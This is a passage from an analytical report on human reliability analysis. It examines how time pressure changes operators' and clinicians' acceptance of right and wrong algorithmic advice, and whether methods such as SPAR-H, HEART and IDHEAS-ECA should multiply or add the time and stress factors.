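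They explained these results with an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for each possible answer builds up over time and people choose the first answer to reach a threshold. The aid can act as an advisor, by influencing how people process what they see on the screen, or as a trigger, by counting as evidence itself and pushing the recommended answer directly towards the threshold.

A simplified example, with invented numbers and no random variation, shows the difference. Suppose that two aircraft really are in conflict. Evidence for "conflict" builds up at 4 units per second and evidence for "no conflict" at 2, and the threshold is 8. Without advice, the correct answer wins after 2 seconds. Now the aid wrongly recommends "no conflict":

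- If the advice slows the evidence for "conflict" to 3 units per second, the correct answer still wins, but after 2.7 seconds.
- If the advice adds 3 units per second to "no conflict", the wrong answer wins after 1.6 seconds.

In the first case, the person can still reject wrong advice based on their own evidence, so acceptance depends partly on whether the advice is right. In the second, the advice can determine the decision almost regardless of the evidence, which is closer to accepting it without checking.

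Strickland and colleagues found that people used the 75% aid mainly as an advisor, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of the 95% aid. People who did this more also reported more trust in the aid. In an earlier study from the same research group, *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 such decisions, either alone or with a 90% reliable aid. In that study's model, the advice inhibited the opposite answer, as in the first case above, so people could not decide without first looking at the aircraft.

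If this pattern holds generally, people are least selective about following the most reliable aids. That would worsen the problem with accurate advice, because *r* would be highest where wrong recommendations are rare and hard to anticipate.

Strickland and colleagues varied reliability, not deadlines, so any conclusion about deadlines is an inference from their model. Correct answers given against wrong advice are slow, so a deadline would cut them off first. In the example, a limit of 2.5 seconds would leave enough time for the correct answer without advice but not against wrong advice. Such models also usually represent haste as a lower threshold. Halving the threshold would halve the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, from 1.3 seconds to 0.7, and random variation could then make the wrong answer finish first more often. Time pressure might therefore make people less selective about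 which advice they accept, even if they use the aid as an advisor.

Zhang and colleagues also found that wrong advice slows people down. They had 36 students sort shapes into two categories, with up to two seconds per shape, using aids that were 82% or 50% reliable. In a second experiment, where aids of different reliability appeared in random order, an aid's overall reliability mattered less and the accuracy of each suggestion mattered more. In the formula, raising *r* also widens the gap between performance with right and wrong advice, so this result doesn't show that people had become better at judging individual suggestions.

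Zhang and colleagues' first experiment probably understates how often people accept advice without checking it. They excluded four students who were right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong, on the grounds that these students had not actively engaged in the task. Because there were only two categories, the excluded students must have followed the wrong advice more than half the time.

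Displaying a confidence level with each recommendation can make it easier for people to accept recommendations selectively. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each, followed by an aid's report of a possible target with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. The stated confidence matched how often a target was present. With clear images, students reported a target 34%, 52% and 77% of the time, so they followed the stated confidence closely.

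The students were much less able to tell right reports from wrong ones at the same level of confidence. The published averages imply that, with clear images and 75% confidence, students reported a target in 81% of the images that contained one and 63% of those that did not. With poor images and an aid described as expert, the figures were 84% and 87%. These students accepted confident reports about as often when the reports were wrong as when they were right. A hurried operator who has only glanced at the readings may have similar trouble telling right advice from wrong.

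Even partial selectivity would change the balance considerably. If the hurried alarm operator still accepts 80% of right recommendations unchecked but only 50% of wrong ones, the error rate with wrong advice falls from 0.82 to 0.55, and the crossover point rises from 3.3% to about 6.1%.

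## Whether laboratory results hold in daily work

Most of the experiments on time pressure set a time limit for each case, often with a visible countdown, and many tested students or other novices. At work, pressure usually has other sources. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) lists rising caseloads, productivity targets that affect income, and urgent examinations that interrupt other work. People under these pressures might rely on algorithmic advice more or less than the experiments suggest. If following the advice creates extra work, they might even ignore it more when busy.

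### Countdowns and queues

In countdown experiments, the case ends when time runs out. Someone with a queue of ten cases can still spend five minutes on the first one if it looks doubtful, although the other nine then wait longer. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026) describes an emergency department where an AI analysed a typical chest X-ray in about 10 seconds, while the radiologist's report took a median of 3.3 hours, including backlog and overnight delays. Those radiologists were still free to check a particular image. This freedom could make people rely less on algorithmic recommendations than they do in countdown experiments.

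However, a queue also rewards people for saving time, as Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiments did. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a team that reviews AI drafts, shows that checking any one draft causes more delay when the queue is congested. In the model, missed errors can also return as rework and make the queue longer. People therefore have a stronger reason to check if they have to correct the errors they miss than if someone else does.

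In *Algorithm Reliance*, Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026) ran an experiment in which participants served a queue of simulated customers. Participants recommended jokes based on each customer's ratings of four other jokes, and could select an algorithm's choice with one click. In the busy condition, a new customer arrived every 8 seconds on average. Participants earned more for jokes that customers liked and for short waits, but no customer had a deadline.

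Participants were more willing to use the advice when the load was heavier and when the algorithm was better, so a queue can increase reliance even without a countdown. They worked faster than people without an algorithm only when the load was high and they had the better of the two algorithms. Participants in that condition also increasingly defaulted to the advice in later rounds. An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), offers an explanation other than pressure, which is that busier people serve more customers and so get more experience of the algorithm and more feedback on it. Pressure and experience are also hard to separate in any workplace where the busiest people use a tool the most.

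Load can also change which cases people handle. In *What's in a Queue?*, Kagan (2026) had online participants fill grocery orders of different sizes without help from an algorithm. Just after a new order arrived, participants who could choose were more than twice as likely to take an easy order out of turn, and they worked about 20% faster after adjustment for complexity. Radiologists who did the same would agree with an AI more often at busy moments because they were reading easier scans. But hiding the queue barely changed participants' speed or accuracy over the whole session. Kagan suggests that people offset these bursts by slowing down in quieter periods, so a visible queue may not put steady pressure on people as a visible clock does.

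Professionals may also resist wrong advice better than novices. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 23% of the time, compared with 63% for the same scans without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time both with and without it.

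Experience protected less against wrong advice in a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews. When the suggested category was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Neither result shows how experts respond to wrong advice when they are hurried. Experts may check advice faster, and the same caseload would then put them under less time pressure.

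### When ignoring the advice is quicker

In most of the experiments, accepting the advice was quickest, but in a clinic it is often quicker to ignore it. For example, a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine creates work if the clinician accepts it and goes away if the clinician dismisses it. A clinician who wants to save time will therefore ignore the advice, the opposite of what many laboratory researchers expect.

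Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

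Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. By that estimate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit and about 10% with two more. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

The number of patients or visits per year had no significant effect, but time pressure may still matter, because an annual total does not measure pace. A part-time clinician with few visits a year could be as rushed during each visit as a full-time one. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions, and they compared clinicians with one another rather than comparing each clinician's busy and quiet days. They also did not review whether each dismissal was a mistake. Many repeated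 reminders were probably uninformative, so ignoring them may have been sensible.

This behaviour is often called alert fatigue, a term that covers at least two explanations. People may have too many alerts to sort the useful ones from the rest, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. Ancker and colleagues found support for the first explanation but not the second, since responses to six new reminders did not generally decline over time. They also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

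More recent work describes the same problem without settling its cause. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is less than five seconds per alert, hardly enough time to consult a patient's record. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

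If dismissing an alarm takes one click and escalating it means a long call to the supervisor, a busy operator could accept more recommendations to dismiss and fewer to escalate, with no overall change in *r*.

Emergency medical crews work under more acute pressure, but the evidence about them comes from practitioners' own reports. For *From 911 to Hospital*, researchers interviewed 25 emergency clinicians across the United States, who described tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training" under stress. They worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context, reduce their autonomy and add friction to their work. Much of this concerned AI support they might get in future, so it does not show whether they would follow wrong advice. The paper also cites a simulated cardiac emergency in which stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, although their communication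 and recall got worse. Crews might be more likely to keep checking an AI's advice under stress if they rehearsed the check as one of those steps.

### Caseload and time of day in hospitals

Studies of colonoscopy compare how well doctors use AI early and late in the working day. The AI marks possible polyps on the live video. Researchers measure the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

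Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 procedures in Montreal by their position in the doctor's daily schedule. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, compared procedures done in the earlier and later hours of each half-day, using 1,780 procedures from two randomized trials in Wuhan.

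| Study and group | Detection rate, earlier | Detection rate, later |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, no AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Huang and colleagues, polyp detection | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Lu and colleagues, no AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, polyp detection only | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Lu and colleagues, all AI groups | 23.0% | 22.1% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors responded less to the prompts as the day went on. But their results would also fit tired doctors searching less carefully and trusting the software to mark anything important. Recordings could help distinguish these explanations by showing whether the software had marked the adenomas that doctors missed. The patients and doctors may also have differed between earlier and later procedures, since only doctors with long lists perform a fourth.

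Lu and colleagues conclude that AI can prevent the late decline. However, some of their AI groups used a system that monitors how the doctor withdraws the scope. With AI polyp detection alone, the detection rate fell by about as much as in Montreal, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The rate also fell without AI, so the software was still useful late in the session. Another trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), found a larger benefit after noon (15.6%) than before (11.0%).

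Time of day is only a rough proxy for workload, because it also reflects fatigue and the mix of patients. The detection rate also does not show whether doctors acted on false prompts, since a false prompt does not lead to an adenoma whether or not the doctor acts on it.

The largest of these studies, *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs, from before and after eight hospital sites introduced an AI. For 53,880 scans, it directly compares the radiologist's diagnosis with the AI's. When the AI flagged a clot, radiologists disagreed in 18.5% of cases on day shifts, 16.3% on evening shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Disagreement was also similar on weekdays and weekends, and between radiologists who had read few of these scans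 and those who had read many.

This is weak evidence that load has no effect. Evening shifts produced more than three times as many of these scans as day shifts, but the comparison does not account for how many radiologists were working. The count of scans per radiologist covers only lung-clot scans. The average radiologist read about ten of these a month, so the count leaves out most of the work that might have kept them busy. If the AI flagged the same share of scans on every shift, a rough 95% range for the difference between day and night is about zero to 6 percentage points.

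Agreement changed much more over time. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year but 12% by the second. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues note that radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right or come to defer to it too much. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and liability.

### Why agreement does not reveal overreliance

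Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results, but this does not show that they relied on it almost totally. They diagnosed clots in only about 10% of scans, so they would have agreed with about 90% of its negative results even if they had ignored the AI and diagnosed clots in a random tenth of scans.

More generally, agreement rises when cases get easier, when the advice gets more accurate, and when people accept more advice unchecked. For a decision with two options, and with *a*, *r* and *e* as before,

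$$\text{agreement} = (1-a)\,[1-(1-r)e] + a\,[r+(1-r)e]$$

Suppose that an operator starts with *a* = 0.10, *r* = 0.20 and *e* = 0.10. Three quite different changes each raise agreement to 90.1%:

| Change | Agreement | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice followed | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 8.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| Easier cases (*e* falls to 0.03) | 90.1% | 2.4% | 22.4% | 4.4% |
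| Better advice (*a* falls to 0.03) | 90.1% | 8.0% | 28.0% | 8.6% |
| More unchecked acceptance (*r* rises to 0.45) | 90.1% | 5.5% | 50.5% | 10.0% |

Only the last change makes the operator more likely to follow wrong advice. A manager who tracked how often the operator agreed with the advice could not distinguish it from the other two, and one who tracked the overall error rate would see that rate stay the same.

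Records of how people use the software help only a little in judging how much they rely on it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often radiologists moved the mouse over the AI's findings to inspect them. The groups that did this least (for 8% of alerts) and most (45%) each agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings, while a group in between agreed with 91%. The group that inspected least may have bypassed the AI, while the group that inspected most may have examined its findings sceptically.

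Reading times are also ambiguous. In a German screening programme described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those it left unclassified. They may have checked the tagged examinations less carefully, or those examinations may have been easier to read. Reading times from the group without AI would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers could not measure them.

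Low agreement is also hard to interpret. A clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because the patient is a known exception (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, 2026). Even people who distrust an AI can agree with it most of the time. In a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely, 51% reported trusting the AI when it agreed with them and 3% when it did not (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 2026).

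### Finding the wrong advice

None of these workplace studies measured whether people follow wrong recommendations more often when they are busier. In some jobs, even the basic experiments are missing. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026) reports that no comparable experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

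One solution is to insert wrong recommendations on purpose, as Dratsch and colleagues did for 12 of their last 40 mammograms. A hospital could do this at random in busy and quiet periods, and a second reader would check each of these cases before the wrong advice could affect a patient. Because the errors are inserted at random, cases with right and wrong advice are about equally difficult on average, so the gap between their error rates is a fair estimate of *r*. In the table, the gap is 20 percentage points for the operator with easier cases and 45 for the one who checks less, although both agree with the AI equally often. The hospital could also withhold the advice from another random set of cases to measure how load affects *e*.

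Seeding errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure, because people who notice many obvious errors may trust the tool less and check more. Seeded errors therefore need to be rare and to resemble the algorithm's real mistakes.

The alternative is to review real cases afterwards. Reviewers should judge a random sample without seeing the AI's answer or the original decision. The sample must include cases where the two agreed, because those contain all the wrong advice that people accepted. Some hospitals already do part of this. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025), a study without AI, senior radiologists reviewed every emergency report by their juniors, and the researchers calculated workload as reports per hour of each shift. If such records also included an AI's recommendations, researchers could compare how often people accepted wrong advice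 at busy and quiet times.

Follow-up scans are a poor substitute for such a review. Only 3.8% of the patients in the lung-clot study had a second scan within 30 days, and their doctors presumably had a reason to order it. A clot can also form or dissolve in that time, so the second scan may not show which reading of the first was right. A planned review avoids these problems, but it has to cover many cases to find enough wrong recommendations if the AI is accurate.

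## The case for treating time and stress as independent multipliers

Workplace studies have not yet measured how often busy people follow wrong recommendations, so an analyst who wanted to include *r* in an error estimate would have little to base it on. Defenders of SPAR-H and HEART make a similar point about performance shaping factors in general. They accept that fixed multipliers for time and stress are crude, but argue that the multipliers are quick to use, that nobody has the data to model how the factors affect one another, and that most analyses do not need that much precision.

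### The developers' reasons

Much of this defence comes from interviews that Baweja and colleagues held with eight developers and researchers of human reliability methods, including SPAR-H and HEART. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission funded their review (RIL 2024-04) to examine the mathematics of a newer method, IDHEAS-ECA. The interviewees generally acknowledged that they had no strong mathematical justification for multiplying the factors and described it as a historical convention, which goes back to the older nuclear method THERP. All but one thought the factors were interdependent. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* also traces the multipliers to THERP, with expert judgement filling the gaps.

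The reasons for keeping the convention are practical. HEART's developer found multiplication simple and intuitive, and had considered percentages, but people had trouble understanding them. A developer of SLIM, a method that adds up experts' weighted ratings of each factor, also preferred to start with the simplest model, because non-linear ones had not predicted better. Longer lists of factors may not help much either. *How Many Performance Shaping Factors are Necessary for Human Reliability Analysis?* notes that some methods have 50 or more, but that it is unclear how much this has improved the analysis.

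The developers of NARA, a nuclear version of HEART, looked for interactions between factors in a limited amount of data and in sessions with experts, but found no robust pattern. They also liked that multiplying tends to give higher estimates than adding, since overestimating a risk is usually safer than underestimating it.

Several interviewees cared more about finding weak points than about exact rates. HEART's developer treats a calculated probability above 1 as a sign of a serious problem worth investigating. A plant's risk assessment also covers many human errors that matter little to the overall risk, and it already allows for wide uncertainty in each estimate. For these reasons, one interviewee argued, analysts who assume independence will probably still get reasonable numbers if the base probabilities are reasonable.

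Simple formulas should also help analysts agree, because they leave fewer judgements to make, but the evidence for this is weaker. Xing and Chang (2018), in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data*, count about fifty methods worldwide and report that estimates vary between methods and between analysts. Bell and Williams cite validation studies in which HEART's quick assessments broadly correlated with known data and gave insights equivalent to those from more complicated methods. These results don't show that analysts agree, because a method can do well on average even if individual analysts disagree.

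### Adding or multiplying

Suppose a shortage of time alone raises an error rate from 1% to 10%, and stress alone raises it from 1% to 2%. If the effects multiply, an operator under both conditions will err 20% of the time. If they add, the rate will be 11%, which is the original 1% plus 9 points for time and 1 point for stress. Experiments that vary two conditions separately and together can test which rule is more accurate.

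Baweja and colleagues conclude that the existing experiments mostly favour adding effects over multiplying them. Studies of heat, noise and other environmental stresses gave somewhat mixed results, but rarely found a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate ones. Few papers have compared the two rules across many studies. Baweja and colleagues name two, an earlier conference paper by Xing and others and Liu and Liu's *Combined Effect of Multiple Performance Shaping Factors on Human Reliability* (2020), and read both as favouring addition too.

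Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff reached a similar view after identifying more than 200 relevant papers. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra report that adding the separate effects of factors predicted their combined effect in most of the data, while multiplying them tended to overestimate it. One exception is that sometimes a factor matters only when another is severe, as when mental fatigue has little effect on simple tasks but does affect complex ones. Another is that when two factors draw on the same limited mental resource, such as working memory, their combined effect can be greater than the sum of their separate effects.

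The second exception could well apply to time and stress, since NARA's developer told Baweja and colleagues that both reduce people's cognitive resources. Results for heat and noise may therefore have little bearing on time and stress.

Two of the experiments that Xing and colleagues use as examples show how much the answer can vary. In one, pilots read aircraft dials in a centrifuge at two levels of acceleration while the dials became dimmer. The last two columns apply each rule to the published error rates, taking 7% as the starting point:

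| Brightness of dials | Misread at 2 g | Misread at 4 g | 4 g, predicted by adding | 4 g, predicted by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 7% | 15% | | |
| 10 times dimmer | 10% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| 100 times dimmer | 20% | 45% | 28% | 43% |
| 1,000 times dimmer | 50% | 63% | 58% | 107% |

Multiplying the effects of dimness and acceleration works well until the error rate gets high, and then it predicts an impossible 107%. Adding them does better for the dimmest dials but badly underestimates the errors at one step brighter. At a setting brighter than any in the table, acceleration made no difference.

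In the other experiment, which involved time pressure directly, Leon and Revelle gave 120 students geometric analogies to solve. Without time pressure, the students got 1.2% of the simple problems and 8.3% of the complex ones wrong. With it, they got 4.6% of the simple problems wrong. If the effects of complexity and time pressure were added, the predicted error rate on complex problems under pressure would be 11.7%. If they were multiplied, it would be 31.8%. The actual rate was 37.5%, higher than both predictions.

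One experiment cannot outweigh 200 papers, but it shows that multiplying is not always the cautious choice. Multiplying, which NARA's developers liked for its high estimates, is also less cautious than adding when one factor is favourable and the other is not. With SPAR-H's multipliers for extra time (0.1) and high stress (2), multiplying turns a base probability of 0.01 into 0.002, while adding the two changes gives 0.01 × (1 − 0.9 + 1), or 0.011, which is more than five times as high.

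IDHEAS-ECA, the newer method that Baweja and colleagues examined, uses both rules. It calculates the probability of each kind of cognitive failure, such as failing to detect a signal or misunderstanding the situation, as

$$\left[1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - B_i)\right] \times \left[1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M}(W_j - 1)\right] \times \frac{1}{R}$$

The first bracket covers three basic factors: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Each contributes an error probability *B*, and the bracket gives the chance of at least one error. With probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, for example, that chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. The second bracket adds up the weights *W* of up to 17 other factors, including time pressure and stress. *R* allows for the chance that operators will recover from the error.

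If the SPAR-H values for the alarm replace the method's own and there is no recovery, adding gives 0.01 × (1 + 9 + 1), or 0.11, while multiplying gives 0.2. The gap widens as more factors apply. If the operator is also inexperienced, with another multiplier of 10, adding gives 0.20, while uncorrected multiplication gives an impossible probability of 2.

Adding weights does not guarantee a valid probability either. Baweja and colleagues tested the formula with the three most severe weights for each kind of failure and a range of base probabilities, giving 3,671 scenarios per kind. They report in the main text that the result exceeded 1 in about 1% to nearly 50% of scenarios, but their detailed results range from 2% for failures of team coordination to 86% for failures of understanding. The highest result was 47.96, which may be the source of the "nearly 50%" figure. These scenarios were deliberately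 severe, but analysts often use these methods for severe situations. Baweja and colleagues recommend an S-shaped transformation that would keep the estimates in the same order and below 1.

### The choice of scale

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms. For the alarm, with logarithms to base 10,

$$\log(0.01) + \log(10) + \log(2) = -2 + 1 + 0.3 = -0.7$$

and a logarithm of −0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.2. On this scale, short time always adds 1 and high stress always adds 0.3, regardless of the other factors. This may be why Bell and Williams call HEART an "additive factors method" even though its formula multiplies.

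SLIM's factors also have a multiplicative effect on the error probability, although Baweja and colleagues describe the method as an exception because it adds the factors' weighted ratings. The total gives the logarithm of the error probability, so adding a rating to the total multiplies the probability.

Whether two factors interact can therefore depend on the scale. Suppose that the operator with too little time and high stress errs 15% of the time. On the ordinary scale, the factors make each other worse, because 15% is more than the 11% that addition predicts. On the logarithmic scale, they partly cancel out, because 15% is less than the 20% that multiplication predicts.

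This also explains why the word "independent" is confusing in this debate. Baweja and colleagues describe SPAR-H as treating its factors independently because it multiplies each one without regard to the others. They also argue that the effects of independent factors should add, and that multiplication may suit factors that are not independent. The first claim makes sense on a logarithmic scale and the second on an ordinary one.

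*A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ability and motivation multiply each other's effects on performance. Each analysis used 40 to 55 datasets covering 8,507 to 11,283 people. Xing and colleagues include it among the studies that do not support multiplication. But this evidence is ambiguous for human reliability analysis, because effects that add on a performance score may not add on an error probability.

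Changing the scale cannot remove every interaction. If pressure reduces errors in one situation and increases them in another, it will do so on any scale that preserves the order of error rates. Rice and colleagues found such a reversal when they compared reliable and unreliable aids.

### One deadline, two multipliers

Even the right rule for combining factors gives the wrong answer if two of them describe the same thing. Road engineers have a similar problem when they estimate the combined effect of several safety measures. The Texas Department of Transportation allows them to multiply the effects only if the effects are independent and do not overlap (*TxDOT's 5.4.5.3 Multiplicative Method*).

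In *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, Laumann and Rasmussen (2014) argue that time and stress overlap in SPAR-H. They interviewed consultants who had used the method in the petroleum industry and read some of the resulting analyses. They found it peculiar that the method counts time pressure as stress rather than as part of available time. One SPAR-H guide also lists perceived time pressure under available time, which makes it even easier to count the same deadline twice.

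Boring found that analysts' ratings of time and stress had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis and 0.50 for action. Overlapping definitions could explain this, as some have suggested. But emergencies often leave operators with little time and also put them in danger, so the two ratings would tend to rise together even if every analyst kept the two concepts separate.

Suppose the alarm operator has two minutes for the check but no other alarms or calls, and any strain comes only from the deadline. An analyst who counts the deadline once gets an error probability of 0.1. One who also rates the strain as high stress gets 0.2, and one who rates it as extreme stress gets 0.5. The three agree about what is happening in the control room, but their estimates differ by up to a factor of five. Simple arithmetic therefore does not ensure consistent estimates if analysts disagree about the inputs.

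Laumann and Rasmussen propose counting all time pressure under the time factor and limiting stress to "threat stress", the fear of physical or psychological harm. They also suggest a multiplier of 50 when there is barely enough time, partly because THERP gives an error probability of 0.5 for the first minutes after an alarm. For the operator with only a deadline, this multiplier would give an error probability of 0.01 × 50, or 0.5, so their proposal would remove the double counting without lowering the estimate.

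The IDHEAS methods separate time and stress differently. Xing and Chang divide the error probability into one part for running out of time and another for cognitive errors that people make even when they have enough time. Xing and colleagues combine felt time pressure and stress in a single factor that affects only the second part. This division seems sensible because an operator can feel rushed with plenty of time left.

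The evidence is harder to divide in the same way. Xing and colleagues used Leon and Revelle's experiment as evidence about time pressure, while Bell and Williams used it to revise HEART's multiplier for emotional stress. Leon and Revelle told the students that they had little time and that unfinished problems would count as errors, but the students had enough time. The experiment therefore measured the effect of feeling rushed, which counts as stress in SPAR-H, and provides little evidence about an actual shortage of time.

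### How the defences hold up when there is advice

The lack of data is still a good reason for caution, because an analyst who gave *r* an exact value for a control room would mostly be guessing.

However, a fixed time multiplier is also a guess, and it would be wrong even if pressure had no effect on *r*. Suppose the alarm operator always accepts 20% of recommendations unchecked, and pressure only makes the checks hastier, raising *e* from 0.05 to 0.10. The error rate then rises from 0.04 to 0.08 when the advice is right and from 0.24 to 0.28 when it is wrong. Pressure adds 0.04 to both rates, which doubles the first but multiplies the second by only 1.17, so an additive adjustment is exactly right in this case.

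If pressure also raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.8, as in the earlier example, neither rule works. The error rate halves when the advice is right and more than triples when it is wrong. The choice between adding and multiplying therefore depends partly on whether pressure makes people accept advice unchecked, which is disputed.

The preference for high estimates offers less protection than it seems to. SPAR-H's estimate of 0.2 for the alarm is well above the hurried operator's overall error rate of 0.028 when 1% of the advice is wrong, and slightly above the rate of 0.18 when 20% is wrong. But risk assessments often start from a particular fault, such as a failed sensor. If that fault also misleads the algorithm, the relevant figure is the operator's error rate with wrong advice, which is 0.82, or about four times SPAR-H's estimate.

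The wide uncertainty in these assessments can account for estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it does not solve this problem, because here the estimate is too low whenever the algorithm fails.

Fixed multipliers can also mislead an analyst who only wants to find the weakest point. In the SPAR-H calculation, time has the largest multiplier, so the obvious remedy is to give the operator more time. With the same illustrative numbers and 20% wrong advice, removing the time pressure would lower the error rate from 0.18 to 0.08. Improving the algorithm until only 1% of its advice was wrong would lower it to 0.028, but the worksheet has no entry for the algorithm's accuracy. With the better algorithm, giving the operator more time would raise the overall error rate.

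Simplicity remains an advantage when analysts have hundreds of actions to assess. They could start by assuming that the advice is wrong and look more closely only at actions where that assumption would matter to the plant's overall risk. The argument from consistency is weaker, because the existing methods let analysts decide how to count the advice, and that choice can move SPAR-H's estimate for the alarm from 0.91 to 0.02.

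Another way to keep the multipliers might be to change the structure of the risk model, as NARA's developer suggested when Baweja and colleagues asked whether some factors needed different mathematics. For the alarm, an analyst could treat right and wrong advice as separate branches, estimate the error probability in each, and weight the results by *a*. This would make the algorithm's failures visible without a new formula. But if pressure raises *r* as in the example, the branch with right advice needs a time multiplier of 0.5. SPAR-H has time multipliers below 1 only for extra or expansive time, so the analyst would have to rate an operator with two minutes for a three-minute check as having time to spare.

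## The case for making the time and stress factors depend on advice quality

A time multiplier of 0.5 for a hurried operator looks like a mistake, but it follows from the illustrative numbers for the alarm, in which pressure raises *r* from 0.2 to 0.8 and *e* from 0.05 to 0.10. When the advice is wrong, the same numbers give a multiplier of about 3.4. For a mixture of right and wrong advice, the correct time multiplier is

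$$\frac{0.8a + 0.02}{0.2a + 0.04}$$

This comes to 0.67 if 1% of the advice is wrong, 1 at the crossover point of 3.3%, and 2.25 if 20% is wrong. A fixed multiplier can match only one of these values.

Adding the effects does not help, because the adjustment for time would have to be −0.02 when the advice is right and +0.58 when it is wrong. A separate factor for advice quality, such as SPAR-H's multiplier for misleading instruments, does not help either, because short time would still raise the error probability at every level of advice quality. Whether factors are added or multiplied, an independent factor changes the error probability in the same direction whatever the other factors are. A method needs a term that contains both time and advice to reproduce a change of direction.

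The direction changes only if pressure raises *r* far enough. Going from 0.2 to 0.8 multiplies the odds of unchecked acceptance by 16. The largest increase in overreliance that Swaroop and colleagues found, from 41% to 59%, only about doubles the odds. A change of that size would raise the alarm operator's *r* from 0.2 to 0.34. If *e* still doubled, the error rate would rise from 0.04 to 0.066 with right advice and from 0.24 to 0.41 with wrong advice. Both increases are 65% to 70%, so a single time multiplier of 1.7 would fit almost perfectly. The close match is partly luck, but fixed multipliers can clearly still work when reliance increases moderately.

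The argument also works if pressure makes people accept less advice, as it might for clinicians who can save time by dismissing reminders. Suppose pressure lowered *r* from 0.5 to 0.2 and left *e* at 0.05. The error rate would rise from 0.025 to 0.04 with right advice and fall from 0.525 to 0.24 with wrong advice. An analyst can represent either view of what pressure does by changing *r*, but can't do so with a fixed time multiplier.

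### Whether checking is part of the task

SPAR-H would have another problem with advice even if pressure had no effect on *r*. To rate the available time, an analyst has to know how long the task takes, which depends on whether the operator checks the advice.

Suppose that checking a recommendation takes at least 40 seconds, accepting it takes 5, and the operator has 30. With all other factors nominal, the analyst could reach any of these results:

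| What counts as the task | Time needed | Time level | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking (diagnosis) | 40 seconds | Inadequate | 1 |
| Accepting, rated as diagnosis | 5 seconds | Nominal | 0.01 |
| Accepting, rated as action | 5 seconds | Extra | 0.0001 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 for the same operator and 30 seconds. An operator who accepts the recommendation will be wrong as often as the algorithm, which might be 1% or 20% of the time. Failure is certain only if the operator insists on checking it and runs out of time. By choosing a time level, the analyst in effect sets *r* to 0 or 1 without discussing reliance.

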